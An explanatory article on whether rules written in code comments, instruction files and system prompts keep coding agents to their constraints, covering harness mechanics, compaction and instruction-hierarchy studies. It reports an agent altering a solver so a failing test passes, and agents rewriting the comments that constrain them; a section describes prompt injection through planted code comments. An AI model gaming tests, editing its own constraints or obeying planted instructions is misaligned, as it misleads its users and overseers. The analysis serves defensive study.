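# Requirements in code comments and system prompts: can written specifications keep language models to their constraints in long coding sessions?

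## The problem and the proposed remedy

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and edit files, run commands and run tests until a software task is done. Developers also give agents rules, such as which libraries to avoid, which files to leave alone, and what must stay true of the code. In long sessions, agents often stop following these rules. One proposed remedy is to write the rules in code comments, in an instruction file in the project, or in the system prompt, which is sent to the model with every request, so that the model processes the rules again each time it works.

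In the blog post *Human Spec*, a programmer describes a typical failure. The programmer was using Claude, Anthropic's language model, on finite-element code, which engineers use to simulate stress or heat in solid bodies. Such programs solve very large systems of linear equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. A sparse matrix stores only the non-zero coefficients, while a dense matrix stores all of them. Some functions worked on sparse matrices, and a test failed because the calling code passed in a dense one. Claude should have fixed the calling code, but it changed the function to accept dense matrices as well.

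On a real problem, that change makes the program run out of memory at once. Suppose a system has a million unknowns and about ten non-zero coefficients in each row (round figures, chosen for illustration). The matrix needs a little over a hundred megabytes in sparse form but eight terabytes in dense form, which stores a million times a million entries at eight bytes each. A small test will not reveal this. One of the programmer's own test descriptions uses a 4-by-4 matrix, and a dense copy of its sixteen numbers takes almost no memory.

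The post mentions no written rule against dense matrices at the time, so Claude may have had no rule to follow. Suppose instead that the programmer had opened the session with the rule "solver functions accept only sparse matrices, and no code converts a matrix to dense form", and that Claude had made the same change three hours later. This can happen, and the reason depends on what the model receives at each step.

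### How a coding agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude. The model cannot act on files by itself. The harness, the program around the model, assembles its input, runs the tools the model calls and stores the history. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for coding, and Codex is OpenAI's.

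The core of a harness is small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a working research agent called Ark whose main loop takes 18 lines of code. In the sparse-matrix case a loop of this kind would run roughly as follows:

1. The programmer types "fix the failing solver test". The harness puts together a request containing the system prompt (the text that the developer or operator places before the conversation), descriptions of the available tools, any project instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and the programmer's message.
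2. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run the test suite. The harness runs it, appends the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
3. The model asks to read the test file and the solver file. The harness appends their contents and sends the longer text.
4. The model asks for an edit and another test run. The harness makes the edit, and the tests pass.
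5. The model answers in plain words, with no tool call. The harness shows the answer to the programmer and the loop ends.

The mistake happens at step 4. Editing either the caller or the solver function would make the test pass, and nothing in the test output favours editing the caller. Only the rule does, so it has to be in the text the model receives at that step.

Valente stresses that models are stateless, retaining nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to rebuild and resend whatever matters. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that after a tool call, OpenAI's harness resends the old input unchanged and adds the latest events at the end. Anthropic's API works the same way by default. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also describes a trial feature that keeps the conversation on the server for a few minutes, so that the harness need send only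 new messages. That changes who stores the text, but the model still receives the conversation only as text in its input, so an agent "remembers" an instruction only if the current input contains it.

The context window limits the combined size of the model's input and output. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, or about 3.5 million characters of English. Agents can fill it because file contents and test logs are long and, as Bolin notes, a single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older parts of the history with a summary, a process called compaction.

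A session is one continuous run of an agent, and each new session in Claude Code begins with a fresh context window. A session consists of turns, which sources count differently. For Bolin and in Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's final answer, however many tool calls it includes. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, each round of tool calls is a turn. "After fifty turns" can therefore mean after fifty user messages or after fifty rounds of tool calls, which may take only a quarter of an hour.

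### Constraints, specifications and compliance

A constraint is a rule that must stay true of the code or of the agent's conduct. Systems engineers have long used the word in nearly this sense. SEBoK's *Constraint (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an engineering reference work, repeats a 1998 definition of a constraint as a requirement or design feature that "cannot be traded off". The agent in the sparse-matrix case traded its constraint off for a passing test. Another definition, from the standard IEEE 1362 as quoted by Squoring, a maker of software-quality tools, covers limits on both a system and the process of developing it. Coding agents need both kinds. A reviewer can check a constraint on the product, such as "No code converts a matrix to dense form", in the finished files. Checking a constraint on conduct, such as "Ask before adding a dependency", requires the record of the session,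 because the finished files do not show whether the agent asked.

Developers can write the same constraint in two ways. A declarative specification states what must hold in the result:

> Solver functions accept only sparse matrices. No code path converts a matrix to dense form.

A step-by-step version prescribes actions:

> If a solver test fails because of a dense matrix, find where the calling code builds the matrix, replace the dense constructor with the sparse one, and rerun the test.

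The second version is easier to carry out but covers only one situation. It does not apply when an agent writes a new solver, or converts a matrix to dense form while printing debugging output. The declarative version covers those cases too, and a reviewer can check the code against it without knowing how the agent wrote the code. But the model has to recognise each time that the rule applies and work out what it requires.

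To measure how well an agent keeps a constraint, researchers need a compliance rate, the share of occasions to obey it on which the agent obeyed:

compliance rate = occasions obeyed ÷ occasions to obey

If an agent edits solver code twenty times and keeps the functions sparse-only in seventeen of those edits, its compliance rate is 85%. Counting every tool call in the session, including the hundreds that have nothing to do with matrices, would bring the rate close to 100% without any change in behaviour. Choosing a rule that the model follows anyway would also bring it close to 100%, so the informative cases are against-default rules, which ask for something the model would not do without instruction.

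Even a high compliance rate can leave a violation likely over a long session. Suppose an agent obeys a constraint on 98% of occasions, and that the occasions are independent. The chance that it gets through fifty of them without a violation is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Independence is an optimistic assumption for code, because once a dense branch is in the file, the model will read it as part of the existing design. The compliance rate may also fall as the session grows longer, which is called a within-session decline.

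### Four ways of losing a constraint

An agent can break a user's rule through any of four different faults, all of which users naturally describe as forgetting. You can usually identify the fault from a log of the requests and the version history of the files.

Sometimes the constraint was never in the model's context, the tokens from which it produced its answer. The programmer put the sparse-matrix rule in an instruction file that the harness did not load, in a comment in a file that the agent never opened, or in a message in yesterday's session. Some harnesses also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second run of the model with its own context window. In Anthropic's developer kit, the subagent does not see the parent's conversation, so a rule given only there does not reach the subagent unless the parent passes it on. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* first advises users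 whose rules are not being followed to check the list of loaded files, because Claude cannot see a file that is missing from it. The remedy is to put the rule where the harness will load it, since rewording a rule that the model never receives has no effect.

In other cases, the log shows that the request that led to the violation contained the constraint, but the model did not act on it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) separates this fault from the previous one and sets up a small test for it. A user asks for a shopping-cart module, then says that all money amounts must be whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, then makes an unrelated request for the three most expensive items, and finally asks for the whole module again. The test checks whether the unrelated request displaces the rule. Loading the instruction file would not prevent this, since the model already has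 the rule. Sharper wording might help, as might removing a conflicting instruction, repeating the rule close to where it applies, or adding an executable check (a program, such as a test or a command filter, that decides whether the constraint was met).

A third possibility is that compaction removed the constraint. The rule appears in the early requests, then disappears when a summary replaces the opening messages. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a plausible reason why summaries omit limits in particular. A summary of work in progress records what the agent has done and what remains, and it can read as complete without mentioning what the agent must not do. For example, "Solver tests: two of five fixed, continue with the conjugate-gradient solver" is a good progress note, but it omits the sparse-matrix rule. The loss can become permanent because later summaries build on earlier ones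 and, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out, nothing restates a rule that has dropped out. Users rarely notice, since they usually cannot see what the summary kept.

Ark shows a cruder form of the same loss because it sends the model only the four most recent steps in full, plus a list of the files already read. If Ark reads a solver file at its second step, the seventh request no longer includes the file's contents or any rule in its comments, but still lists the file as read. The remedy is to keep the constraint outside the history and have the harness reinsert it.

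Finally, the agent may edit or delete the constraint itself. After making the solver accept dense matrices, for example, it may change the comment "sparse matrices only" to "accepts sparse or dense matrices". The comment then matches the code, and the original constraint is no longer there for the agent to follow in the next session. The convention in *Human Spec* forbids the model to edit or delete comments that carry a special mark, and ZenML, in a summary of Anthropic's setup for long-running agents, quotes an instruction calling it "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". An agent can fail to follow these written rules too, so firmer protection has to come from outside the model, through write permissions or human review of every change to the protected lines.

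### The proposal and the doubt about it

The case for persistent text starts from the fact that the model has no memory and works only from its current input. If the harness places a rule in every request, the rule is still there at the four-hundredth, and in this sense the model cannot forget it. Anthropic gives this as its reason for recommending CLAUDE.md over the opening message for lasting rules. Claude Code includes the file's content in every request and rereads the project's main file from disk after compaction. A comment requirement is a constraint written in the source file it governs. Because agents generally read a file before they edit it (Ark's system prompt requires this), the rule also enters the input with the code it protects, shortly before the edit that might break it.

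Written text can also record reasons. In *Context Anchoring*, Garg (2026) argues for keeping decisions in a short document outside the conversation, as external memory for both the developer and the model, because code records outcomes but not the alternatives that people rejected. For example, if a solver does not accept dense matrices, the restriction looks like an oversight, and an agent trying to be helpful will remove it. One line stating that a dense matrix would exhaust memory on any real problem explains why the restriction is there.

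At its strongest, the proposal deals with constraints that never reached the model and constraints that a summary dropped. If the text has some protection, the proposal also deals with constraints that the agent rewrote. It does much less about a constraint that is present but has no effect. The model reads the sparse-matrix rule in the same request as a failing test, an instruction to fix that test and perhaps thousands of lines of other code, and its training also affects what it does. The programmer in *Human Spec* suspects that training has taught models to solve the problem by any means and not to stop too readily for instructions. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", says that there is no guarantee of strict compliance, and refers users who need to block an action to hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed moments regardless of what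 the model decides.

Including an instruction file in every request does not guarantee that its influence on the model stays constant. A 3,000-token file makes up 30% of a 10,000-token request but 0.6% of a 500,000-token request. These percentages do not predict the file's influence by themselves, because a model does not distribute its attention in proportion to length, but they show how much the request around the file can change over a session.

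The advocates' own evidence does not settle whether persistent text keeps an agent to its constraints. The programmer in *Human Spec* was very happy with the method but had not used it for long. Garg reports that at the start of a third session, his document did in thirty seconds what would otherwise have meant reconstructing forty-five minutes of conversation. This is a real gain in getting the right information to the model, but it does not show that the model follows its constraints. Neither of them counted violations. An answer requires knowing how often an agent follows rules that are certainly in its input, and whether that rate holds as the session grows.

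## How a written requirement reaches the model, and which source wins a conflict

Where a rule is written determines when it enters the model's input and affects how much authority the model gives it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rule-following in coding agents, distinguishes six sources of instructions: the harness's default text, the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files and the user's message. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task, such as deploying a release. Comments in source code are a seventh source, which the benchmark leaves out.

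### The order of the input

Bolin explains that each request in Codex begins with a system message that OpenAI's server controls, followed by the tool definitions and the harness's default instructions. A message about file and network permissions comes next, then any instructions the developer has put in the configuration file, both with the role "developer". (A role is a label on each input item that indicates how much weight the model should give it.) According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the contents of AGENTS.md come next, in a message with the role "user". A note of the working directory follows, and then the request the person typed.

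Claude Code uses a similar order. Its system prompt comes first and takes up about 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with representative sizes. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as a user message that follows the system prompt, so developers who want a rule in the system prompt itself have to add it with a launch option. In both harnesses, then, project instructions have the same role as the user's own requests.

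| Place | Who writes it | When it enters the input | Where it sits | Does the harness resend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness default text | Maker of the harness | Start of session | At or near the front | At every step |
| System prompt additions | Developer or operator | Start of session | In the system prompt (Claude Code) or a developer message (Codex) | At every step |
| Tool and skill descriptions | Authors of the tools and skills | Short versions at the start, full text often on demand | Near the front, or where the agent fetched them | At every step, though compaction may drop some |
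| Project instruction file | Project maintainers | Start of session, with some files on demand | User-role message before the first request | At every step |
| Source comment | Anyone who edits the file | When the agent opens the file | Inside tool output | Until compaction |
| User message | User | When the user sends it | At the end, until later text follows it | Until compaction |

Claude Code resends CLAUDE.md without rereading it from disk each time, so edits made during a session don't reach the model until the next compaction or until someone opens the file through the memory command, according to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* says that Codex likewise builds its chain of instruction files once per run.

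The two harnesses also search different folders. Suppose the sparse-matrix rule is in an instruction file inside a `solvers` folder, and the developer starts the agent one level up. Codex doesn't load the rule, because it only collects files from the project root down to the starting folder. Claude Code loads it when the agent first opens a file in `solvers`. But by default, Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or above it. Even a private CLAUDE.local.md has this effect, so one developer's personal notes can keep the team's AGENTS.md rules from loading on that developer's machine.

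Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. It adds the most general files first, so a long root file can leave too little room for the more specific rules in subdirectories.

### Distance from the edit

Every request begins with the system prompt, and everything the agent reads and does accumulates after it. Leaving the prompt there saves money, because a provider can reuse computation from the previous request only for the text that is identical from the first token onwards. A change near the front loses that saving, so when a user changes the permissions mid-session, Codex appends a new message and leaves the old one in place.

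The model doesn't see a requirement in a code comment until the agent opens the file, where the comment appears beside the code. An agent that finds a function by text search may miss the comment, since a search tool like the one in Valente's Ark returns the matching lines without the comment above them.

The table shows the difference in a hypothetical 100,000-token session on the finite-element code, with the sparse-matrix rule both in CLAUDE.md and in a comment near the top of the solver file. Its sizes come from Anthropic's simulation, where the text loaded before the user's first message totals 7,850 tokens and the main source file has 2,400. The table places the CLAUDE.md rule at token 7,000 and assumes a plausible course of events.

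| Tokens so far | Event | Rule in CLAUDE.md | Rule in the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | The user asks for a fix to the failing test | 1,000 tokens back | Absent |
| 20,000 | The agent writes a helper function in a new file | 13,000 back | Absent |
| 43,000 | It edits the solver, which it opened at 40,000 | 36,000 back | 2,700 back |
| 90,000 | It edits the solver again without reopening it | 83,000 back | 49,700 back |
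| 98,000 | It edits the solver after reopening it at 95,000 | 91,000 back | 2,700 back |
| 100,000 | Claude Code compacts the session | About 22,000 back | Present if the harness restores the file |

The comment doesn't help with the helper function at 20,000 tokens, where the agent could easily write a dense conversion. It is nearby at 43,000 and 98,000 tokens, but at 98,000 only because the agent reopened the file.

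Compaction brings the CLAUDE.md rule closer again. The simulation assumes a summary 12% as long as the text it replaces, or about 11,000 tokens here. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the files the agent has used, starting with the most recently modified. The last row of the table assumes five files of 2,000 tokens each. If a file has more than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its path. It would therefore restore the 2,400-token solver with its comment, but only the path if the solver were three times as long.

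Claude Code also supports rules that combine features of the two. A developer can attach a rule to a file-name pattern, and the harness loads it whenever the agent reads or writes a matching file. A rule for everything in `solvers` would appear in the context close to the code and would cover new files that nobody has commented yet. Like a comment, it disappears at compaction and returns only when the agent next reads or writes a matching file.

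### Training models to rank their sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that models are trained to follow when instructions conflict. System messages ranked first, then user messages, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a procedure. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i would accept, then

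Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower-ranked instruction therefore still applies whenever the model can follow it without violating a higher-ranked one. Suppose the system prompt forbids dense matrices and the user asks the agent to make the solver test pass. Fixing the calling code satisfies both instructions, so the hierarchy requires that fix. The two would conflict only if the user asked for a solver that accepts dense matrices, and the agent should then decline that part of the request. By this definition, the failure in *Human Spec* would not have been a conflict even if a written rule had existed, because one available fix met every requirement.

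To train the behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave a model simple high-ranked rules, such as a word it must include or a PIN it must not reveal. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages to try to make the first break each rule, revising them after every attempt, and a short program checked whether the first model had complied. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the responses that passed. For GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI model, the average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score for conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%, but the score for conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. The trained model did slightly worse on ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%. The training tasks were deliberately easy, so that a failure would reflect the wrong priority and not a lack of skill. They do not show whether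 the priority holds through hundreds of tool calls.

Other groups have varied the method. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes FocalLoRA, a 2025 technique that retrains only the parts of a model's attention mechanism that respond to conflicts, and Hiera-Suite, a 2026 training set of agreeing and conflicting system and user messages. The paper's own method pairs two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each, producing one answer for the model to prefer and one to avoid.

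A handful of roles may still be too few for coding agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that a single agent may receive nested AGENTS.md files, skills and tool definitions that deserve different degrees of trust. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model that instructions with lower numbers take precedence. Each coding task paired a short Python problem with twelve style instructions, about six of which should prevail. Across these and a second set of agent tasks, GPT-5.4 passed about 40%, and no model tested reached 50%.

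One wrong choice failed the whole task. If a model got each of six instructions right 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would also pass only about 40% of tasks (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40), so a model could score this low and still handle single rules fairly well. Rewriting the tags in another format lowered the accuracy of leading models by more than 8%, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to number their requirements.

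### Comments and planted instructions

When an agent opens a source file, the contents reach the model in a tool message. Tool messages have the lowest rank, and Guo and colleagues call them "untrusted inputs". A requirement in a code comment therefore ranks below the user's request. It also ranks below the same sentence in AGENTS.md, because the harness loads that file under the user role.

Under the procedure above, the agent should still respect a low-ranked comment such as "sparse matrices only" as long as nothing higher-ranked contradicts it. Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted, and they counted requests for unrelated tasks as conflicting. By that standard, the agent should ignore a comment telling it to email the project's passwords to a stranger, but not a comment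 about the function it is repairing.

The low rank is a defence against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. Anyone who can change a file can write a comment in it, including the author of a library that the project has copied in. The password example is easy to recognise as an attack, but a comment such as "all network calls in this module must use package X" is much harder to recognise because it has the same form as an honest requirement. If the attacker controls package X, an agent that obeys the comment installs the attacker's code. Training models to obey comments more readily would make malicious comments more effective as well as honest ones.

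A developer could use the system prompt to tell the agent that comments with a special mark are binding. Those comments would then carry the system prompt's authority, but an attacker who knows the mark can copy it. Controlling who can write the text is better protection. Claude Code partly does this for instruction files by asking for approval before a project's CLAUDE.md can import files from outside the working directory. Anthropic says the dialog is meant to protect users from files that other people commit to a shared project. For comments, a team has to rely on reviewing changes.

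### What agents did when sources disagreed

Huang and colleagues tested the actual order of precedence in a pilot experiment in April 2026, separate from their main measurements of how often agents follow rules. They used nine model builds, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, and four pairs of contradictory style rules. In each run, they put the two rules of a pair in different sources, and a program checked which rule the agent had followed. They swapped the two rules in half of the runs so that a source could not win just because it held the rule that models already prefer. Of 916 runs, 889 had a clear winner.

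For each build, they ranked the five sources by conflicts won, then averaged the ranks. They also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a strength s and estimates the chance that source i beats source j as 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

| Source | Mean rank (1 is best) | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|
| Project file | 2.22 | +0.65 |
| User message | 2.22 | +0.60 |
| System prompt | 2.22 | +0.57 |
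| Tool description | 3.78 | −0.53 |
| Skill description | 4.56 | −1.29 |

If three sources always beat the other two, their average rank would be exactly 2, so the leading group was not far from winning every such conflict. Based on the fitted strengths, a project file beats a tool description about 76% of the time and a skill description about 87% of the time. It beats the system prompt about 52% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

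Neither position in the input nor a strict instruction hierarchy explains this order. If the latest text won, the user message alone would have ranked first. The system prompt would have ranked above both the project file and the user message under a strict hierarchy. At least for style rules, moving a requirement from CLAUDE.md to the system prompt seems to help little, and a requirement in a skill description will probably lose to any rule that contradicts it.

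The pilot is small, and only six of the nine builds individually showed the exact order. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the builds and the rule pairs, the order held in 96.5% of the samples. They describe the order as a tendency across builds, not a universal ranking.

A larger experiment with other models had less uniform results, which showed that a system prompt's authority depends heavily on the model. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied an instruction's position, role and label while keeping its wording fixed, and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 models with publicly available weights. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, an operator's rule placed first in the input won 63% and 76% of the conflicts in which the model followed one of the two instructions. On Alibaba's Qwen 3 models it won only 6 to 17%, because those models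 mostly followed the later message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the operator's rule less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in a labelled user message. The models' input formats also put tool definitions in the system or developer message, so the role may not be the only cause. Most of the instructions were single lines, and no task ran for more than six tool turns, so the percentages may not hold in long sessions.

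In the same experiment, Laddha and colleagues put two contradictory lines in one message, and the models followed the first line 72 to 95% of the time, including about 75% for the gpt-oss models. This casts doubt on the common assumption that later instructions override earlier ones. According to OpenAI's documentation, AGENTS.md files closer to the working folder override more general ones because they appear later in the prompt. The experiment did not include Codex, whose models may behave differently. Anthropic, by contrast, warns that Claude may pick either of two contradictory rules arbitrarily.

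Contradictory instructions do not always reduce compliance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md file that required a tracking comment at the start of every function and an AGENTS.md file that forbade ordinary comments inside functions. The contradiction had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the tracking comment. One possible reason is that the required comment was very specific and was justified by an internal audit, so the model could treat it as an exception to the general ban.

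Developers can't count on the agent to point out such contradictions. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases that mention a conflict or express doubt, and found them in at most 2.9% of any model's replies to two-way conflicts.

None of these experiments tested a rule in a source comment against a rule elsewhere. The nearest comparison comes from Laddha and colleagues, who tested a user's instruction against one in a tool result. The user's instruction won 77% and 69% of the time on the two gpt-oss models, but only 53% on one of the Qwen 3 models. If comments behave like other tool output, they will lose most direct conflicts with the user on some models and about half on others, and planted comments will win as often as legitimate ones.

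## Requirements written as code comments

The model reads a requirement in a comment together with the code it governs, but the comment arrives as tool output, which ranks below every other source of instructions. The "HUMAN spec" convention of 2025 gets around this low rank by keeping the rule in the comment and adding a clause to the instruction file that makes such comments binding.

### The "HUMAN spec" convention

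The setup in *Human Spec* has four parts:

1. The developer adds a section to the instruction file that forbids the agent to edit or delete any comment block with the mark "HUMAN spec".
2. In the source code, the developer writes a block with that mark, stating how a function or file should look.
3. The section in the instruction file also requires the agent to compare the code with the block. This applies to existing code as well as new code, and the agent must fix whatever does not conform.
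4. If the agent thinks the block should change, it may suggest a new version in its final explanation. The user decides whether to copy the suggestion into the block.

The programmer's published example is a HUMAN spec for a file of solver tests. Claude had been writing many small test functions, some covering several solvers and some only one. The spec asks for parameterised tests that run through every solver type, and for a dictionary called SOLVERS that other tests can also use. In this instance, at least, Claude then compared the existing code with the spec. It noticed that the test file hard-coded the solver settings, cited the spec, and said it would create the dictionary. The programmer considers this method more lasting than a prompt, because an agent in the next session may undo what a prompt achieved.

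The example would not have prevented the sparse-matrix mistake. It asks for tests that use sparse matrices, but it doesn't forbid a solver to accept dense ones. A block for that rule could stand directly above the solver function:

```
# HUMAN spec
# solve() accepts only sparse matrices and raises an error for dense ones.
# No code path in this file converts a matrix to dense form.
# Reason: with a million unknowns, a dense matrix needs 8 TB of memory.
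```

Suppose a test fails because the calling code passes a dense matrix. The agent opens the solver file and finds the comment block just above the lines it plans to change. Adding a branch for dense matrices would make the test pass but break the first rule, and removing that rule would break the clause in the instruction file. Fixing the calling code satisfies both. If small dense matrices seem harmless, the agent can argue for an exception in its final message.

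If an earlier session has already added a dense branch, the duty to fix existing code requires the agent to delete it, but models are not good at deleting. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) shows that models tend to keep code that an edit should remove. Adding 12,800 deletion examples to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced this tendency by 13.9 percentage points on the paper's benchmark, so the weakness comes at least partly from training. Models also remove too much when the code to delete is already identified, which puts at risk any HUMAN spec block next to a function that the agent is replacing.

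The convention also works only if the agent has loaded the clause. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a statement that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior", but source files get no such introduction. An agent without the clause, perhaps because its harness looks for a different file name, sees only a comment with an unusual title. Repeating the ban on edits inside each block would be an easy safeguard.

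The wording also leaves gaps. The code must conform "as closely as possible", which allows a partial fix. The agent may propose changes only in its final explanation, so it has no instruction to stop and ask if it discovers halfway through a long session that it can't satisfy the block.

### Contracts and requirement identifiers

In literate programming, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1984, the programmer writes an essay explaining the program, with pieces of code between the paragraphs, and a tool extracts the code for the compiler. *Human Spec* similarly suggests folding the code away and looking at it only when necessary. Unlike Knuth's prose, which explains the code, a HUMAN spec block takes precedence over the code where the two conflict.

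Design by contract is a closer ancestor. Bertrand Meyer developed it in the 1980s with his programming language, Eiffel. A precondition states what the caller must ensure before calling a function, and a postcondition states what the function guarantees in return. An invariant states what must be true of an object whenever other code can use it. Eiffel can check these conditions while the program runs.

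Jeffrey Sabarese, who builds web applications with several coding agents, moves the contract into comments. His "contract-style comments" list preconditions, postconditions and invariants in a block above the function, and he recommends adding assertions that test some of them at run time. For the solver, such a block might look like this:

```
# CONTRACT: solve(A, b)
# PRE:  A is a square sparse matrix; b has one entry per row of A
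# POST: returns x such that A x = b, within the solver's tolerance
# INV:  no code path converts A to dense form
```

Writing requirements as preconditions makes it clearer which code is at fault than a plain list of rules does. For example, if a solver's precondition is that its input matrix is sparse, then passing it a dense matrix is an error in the calling code, and the solver needs no change.

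But several of Sabarese's invariants, unlike Meyer's, restrict future edits. One bans changing the sort order of a product list without updating the page that displays it. An assertion in the running program can't test that rule, because it concerns what a developer or agent does to two files. Tools that prove contracts correct have the same limit, and they also need the contract in a mathematical language. As evidence, Sabarese quotes endorsements from Claude and other AI assistants. A model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and he gives no count of violations with and without the comments.

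A comment can also contain only an identifier for a requirement written out in another file. *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide by the software company Software Mansion, recommends a table in which each requirement has a unique identifier, a statement with one keyword such as MUST or SHOULD, and preferably a reason. Under its naming scheme, the sparse-matrix rule could be `SOLVER__INPUT__SPARSE_ONLY`. If the developer puts that identifier in comments in the solver file and in its test, a text search finds every place the rule affects. The rule also stays in the table if someone deletes the function. But an agent that sees only the identifier has to open the table to learn the details. Writing out the rule in the comment as well avoids that step, though the two versions can become inconsistent.

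### How comments change what models write

Comments matter most when they supply something the code can't show. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of a one-line function that returns a sorted list. The function is correct only if capital letters should affect the order, and a reader can't tell from the line whether they should. Likewise, a reader can't tell from the solver's code whether its restriction to sparse matrices is deliberate.

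Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested this with three small programs that did not enforce their intended behaviour. One controlled access by applying the first matching rule in a list, but the intended policy was to go by priority, with a ban overriding a permission of equal priority. A small Gemini model had to add a function that followed the policy. It failed all three attempts on each program without a description of the intended behaviour, and succeeded every time with one.

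Descriptions that restated readable code made no difference. Arman and Molybog also found no benefit from general documentation when agents fixed real issues in ten repositories with the source code available. They supplied the text as separate descriptions, but the finding probably applies to comments too. A comment like "loops over the rows" wastes tokens because it repeats the code, while "a dense matrix would exhaust memory" gives the model new information.

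Vitale and colleagues measured how comments affect bug fixing, using 116,372 pairs of faulty and corrected Java methods. They trained two small models to fix the faults and counted how often the output exactly matched the real correction. Without comments, the models matched 3.3% and 5.6% of the corrections. Adding comments only in testing raised these rates to 3.7% and 7.9%, and adding them in both training and testing raised them to 9.8% and 12.8%.

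These gains are probably larger than a developer would see. GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the corrected code, so they could reveal the correction, and Vitale and colleagues present them as an ideal case. The models were also very small by current standards, with 220 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A further analysis is slightly discouraging for anyone writing contracts, because comments on how a method works influenced the output most, while statements of properties such as pre- and postconditions were among the least influential for the larger model.

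In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the most careful experiment on the content of comments. They gave competitive programming problems to four models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Before a model wrote its solution, they started its answer with a block of comments that a stronger model had written for its own solution. They then varied the block and measured how often the first attempt passed the tests.

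| Comment block at the start of the answer | Average change in first-try success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Describes a correct solution | +17.2 |
| Same lines in random order | +11.7 |
| Describes a solution that failed the tests | About 0 |
| Random text of similar length | −17.9 |
| Describes a solution to a different problem | −20.8 |

The third row is hard to interpret because the stronger models failed mostly on difficult problems, which the small models could hardly solve anyway. Pan and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison, taking correct comment blocks and changing only the name of the algorithm or a key step. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of these problems without comments, 70.8% with the correct comments and 48.2% with the altered ones. The other three models also lost nearly all of the gain when the comments were altered. The benefit therefore came almost entirely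 from the comments' correct content rather than their form.

The comments differed from requirements in a source file mainly in that the model received them as the beginning of its own answer. A model tends to continue what it has begun, and it may give less weight to a comment in a file it has just opened. The comments also described solutions, and none was a prohibition.

A different kind of study looked inside the models. Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025), in *Inside Out*, examined three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters each. They fed in Java files with and without comments and recorded each layer's internal state, a list of numbers e. A simple classifier then estimated the probability that comments were present:

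P(e) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·e + b)),

where the e before the exponent is the mathematical constant, and w and b are numbers that the classifier learns. After only 15 pairs of examples, the median accuracy across layers was above 90% for all three models. Something inside the models therefore distinguishes commented code from uncommented code.

Imani and colleagues next shifted the internal states along w or against it until the classifier detected comments that weren't there or missed comments that were. Performance changed by between −90% and +67%, but both extremes are less impressive than they sound. The 67% gain was a rise from three to five successes in translating 12 Java programs into Python. The 90% loss was on a measure of textual similarity and probably came mostly from irrelevant text in the output, since trimming that text raised similarity from 72 to 82. The researchers also didn't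 try shifts in random directions, which would have shown how much of the effect came simply from disturbing the model. The study is good evidence that models represent comments separately, but weak evidence about how much this affects their performance.

### False and outdated comments

When a comment disagrees with the code, the comment is probably out of date if it is a description, but the code is wrong if the comment is a requirement. A model that finds "accepts only sparse matrices" above a function with a dense branch has to work out which kind of comment it is reading. The HUMAN spec mark shows that the comment is a requirement, whereas an ordinary comment could be either.

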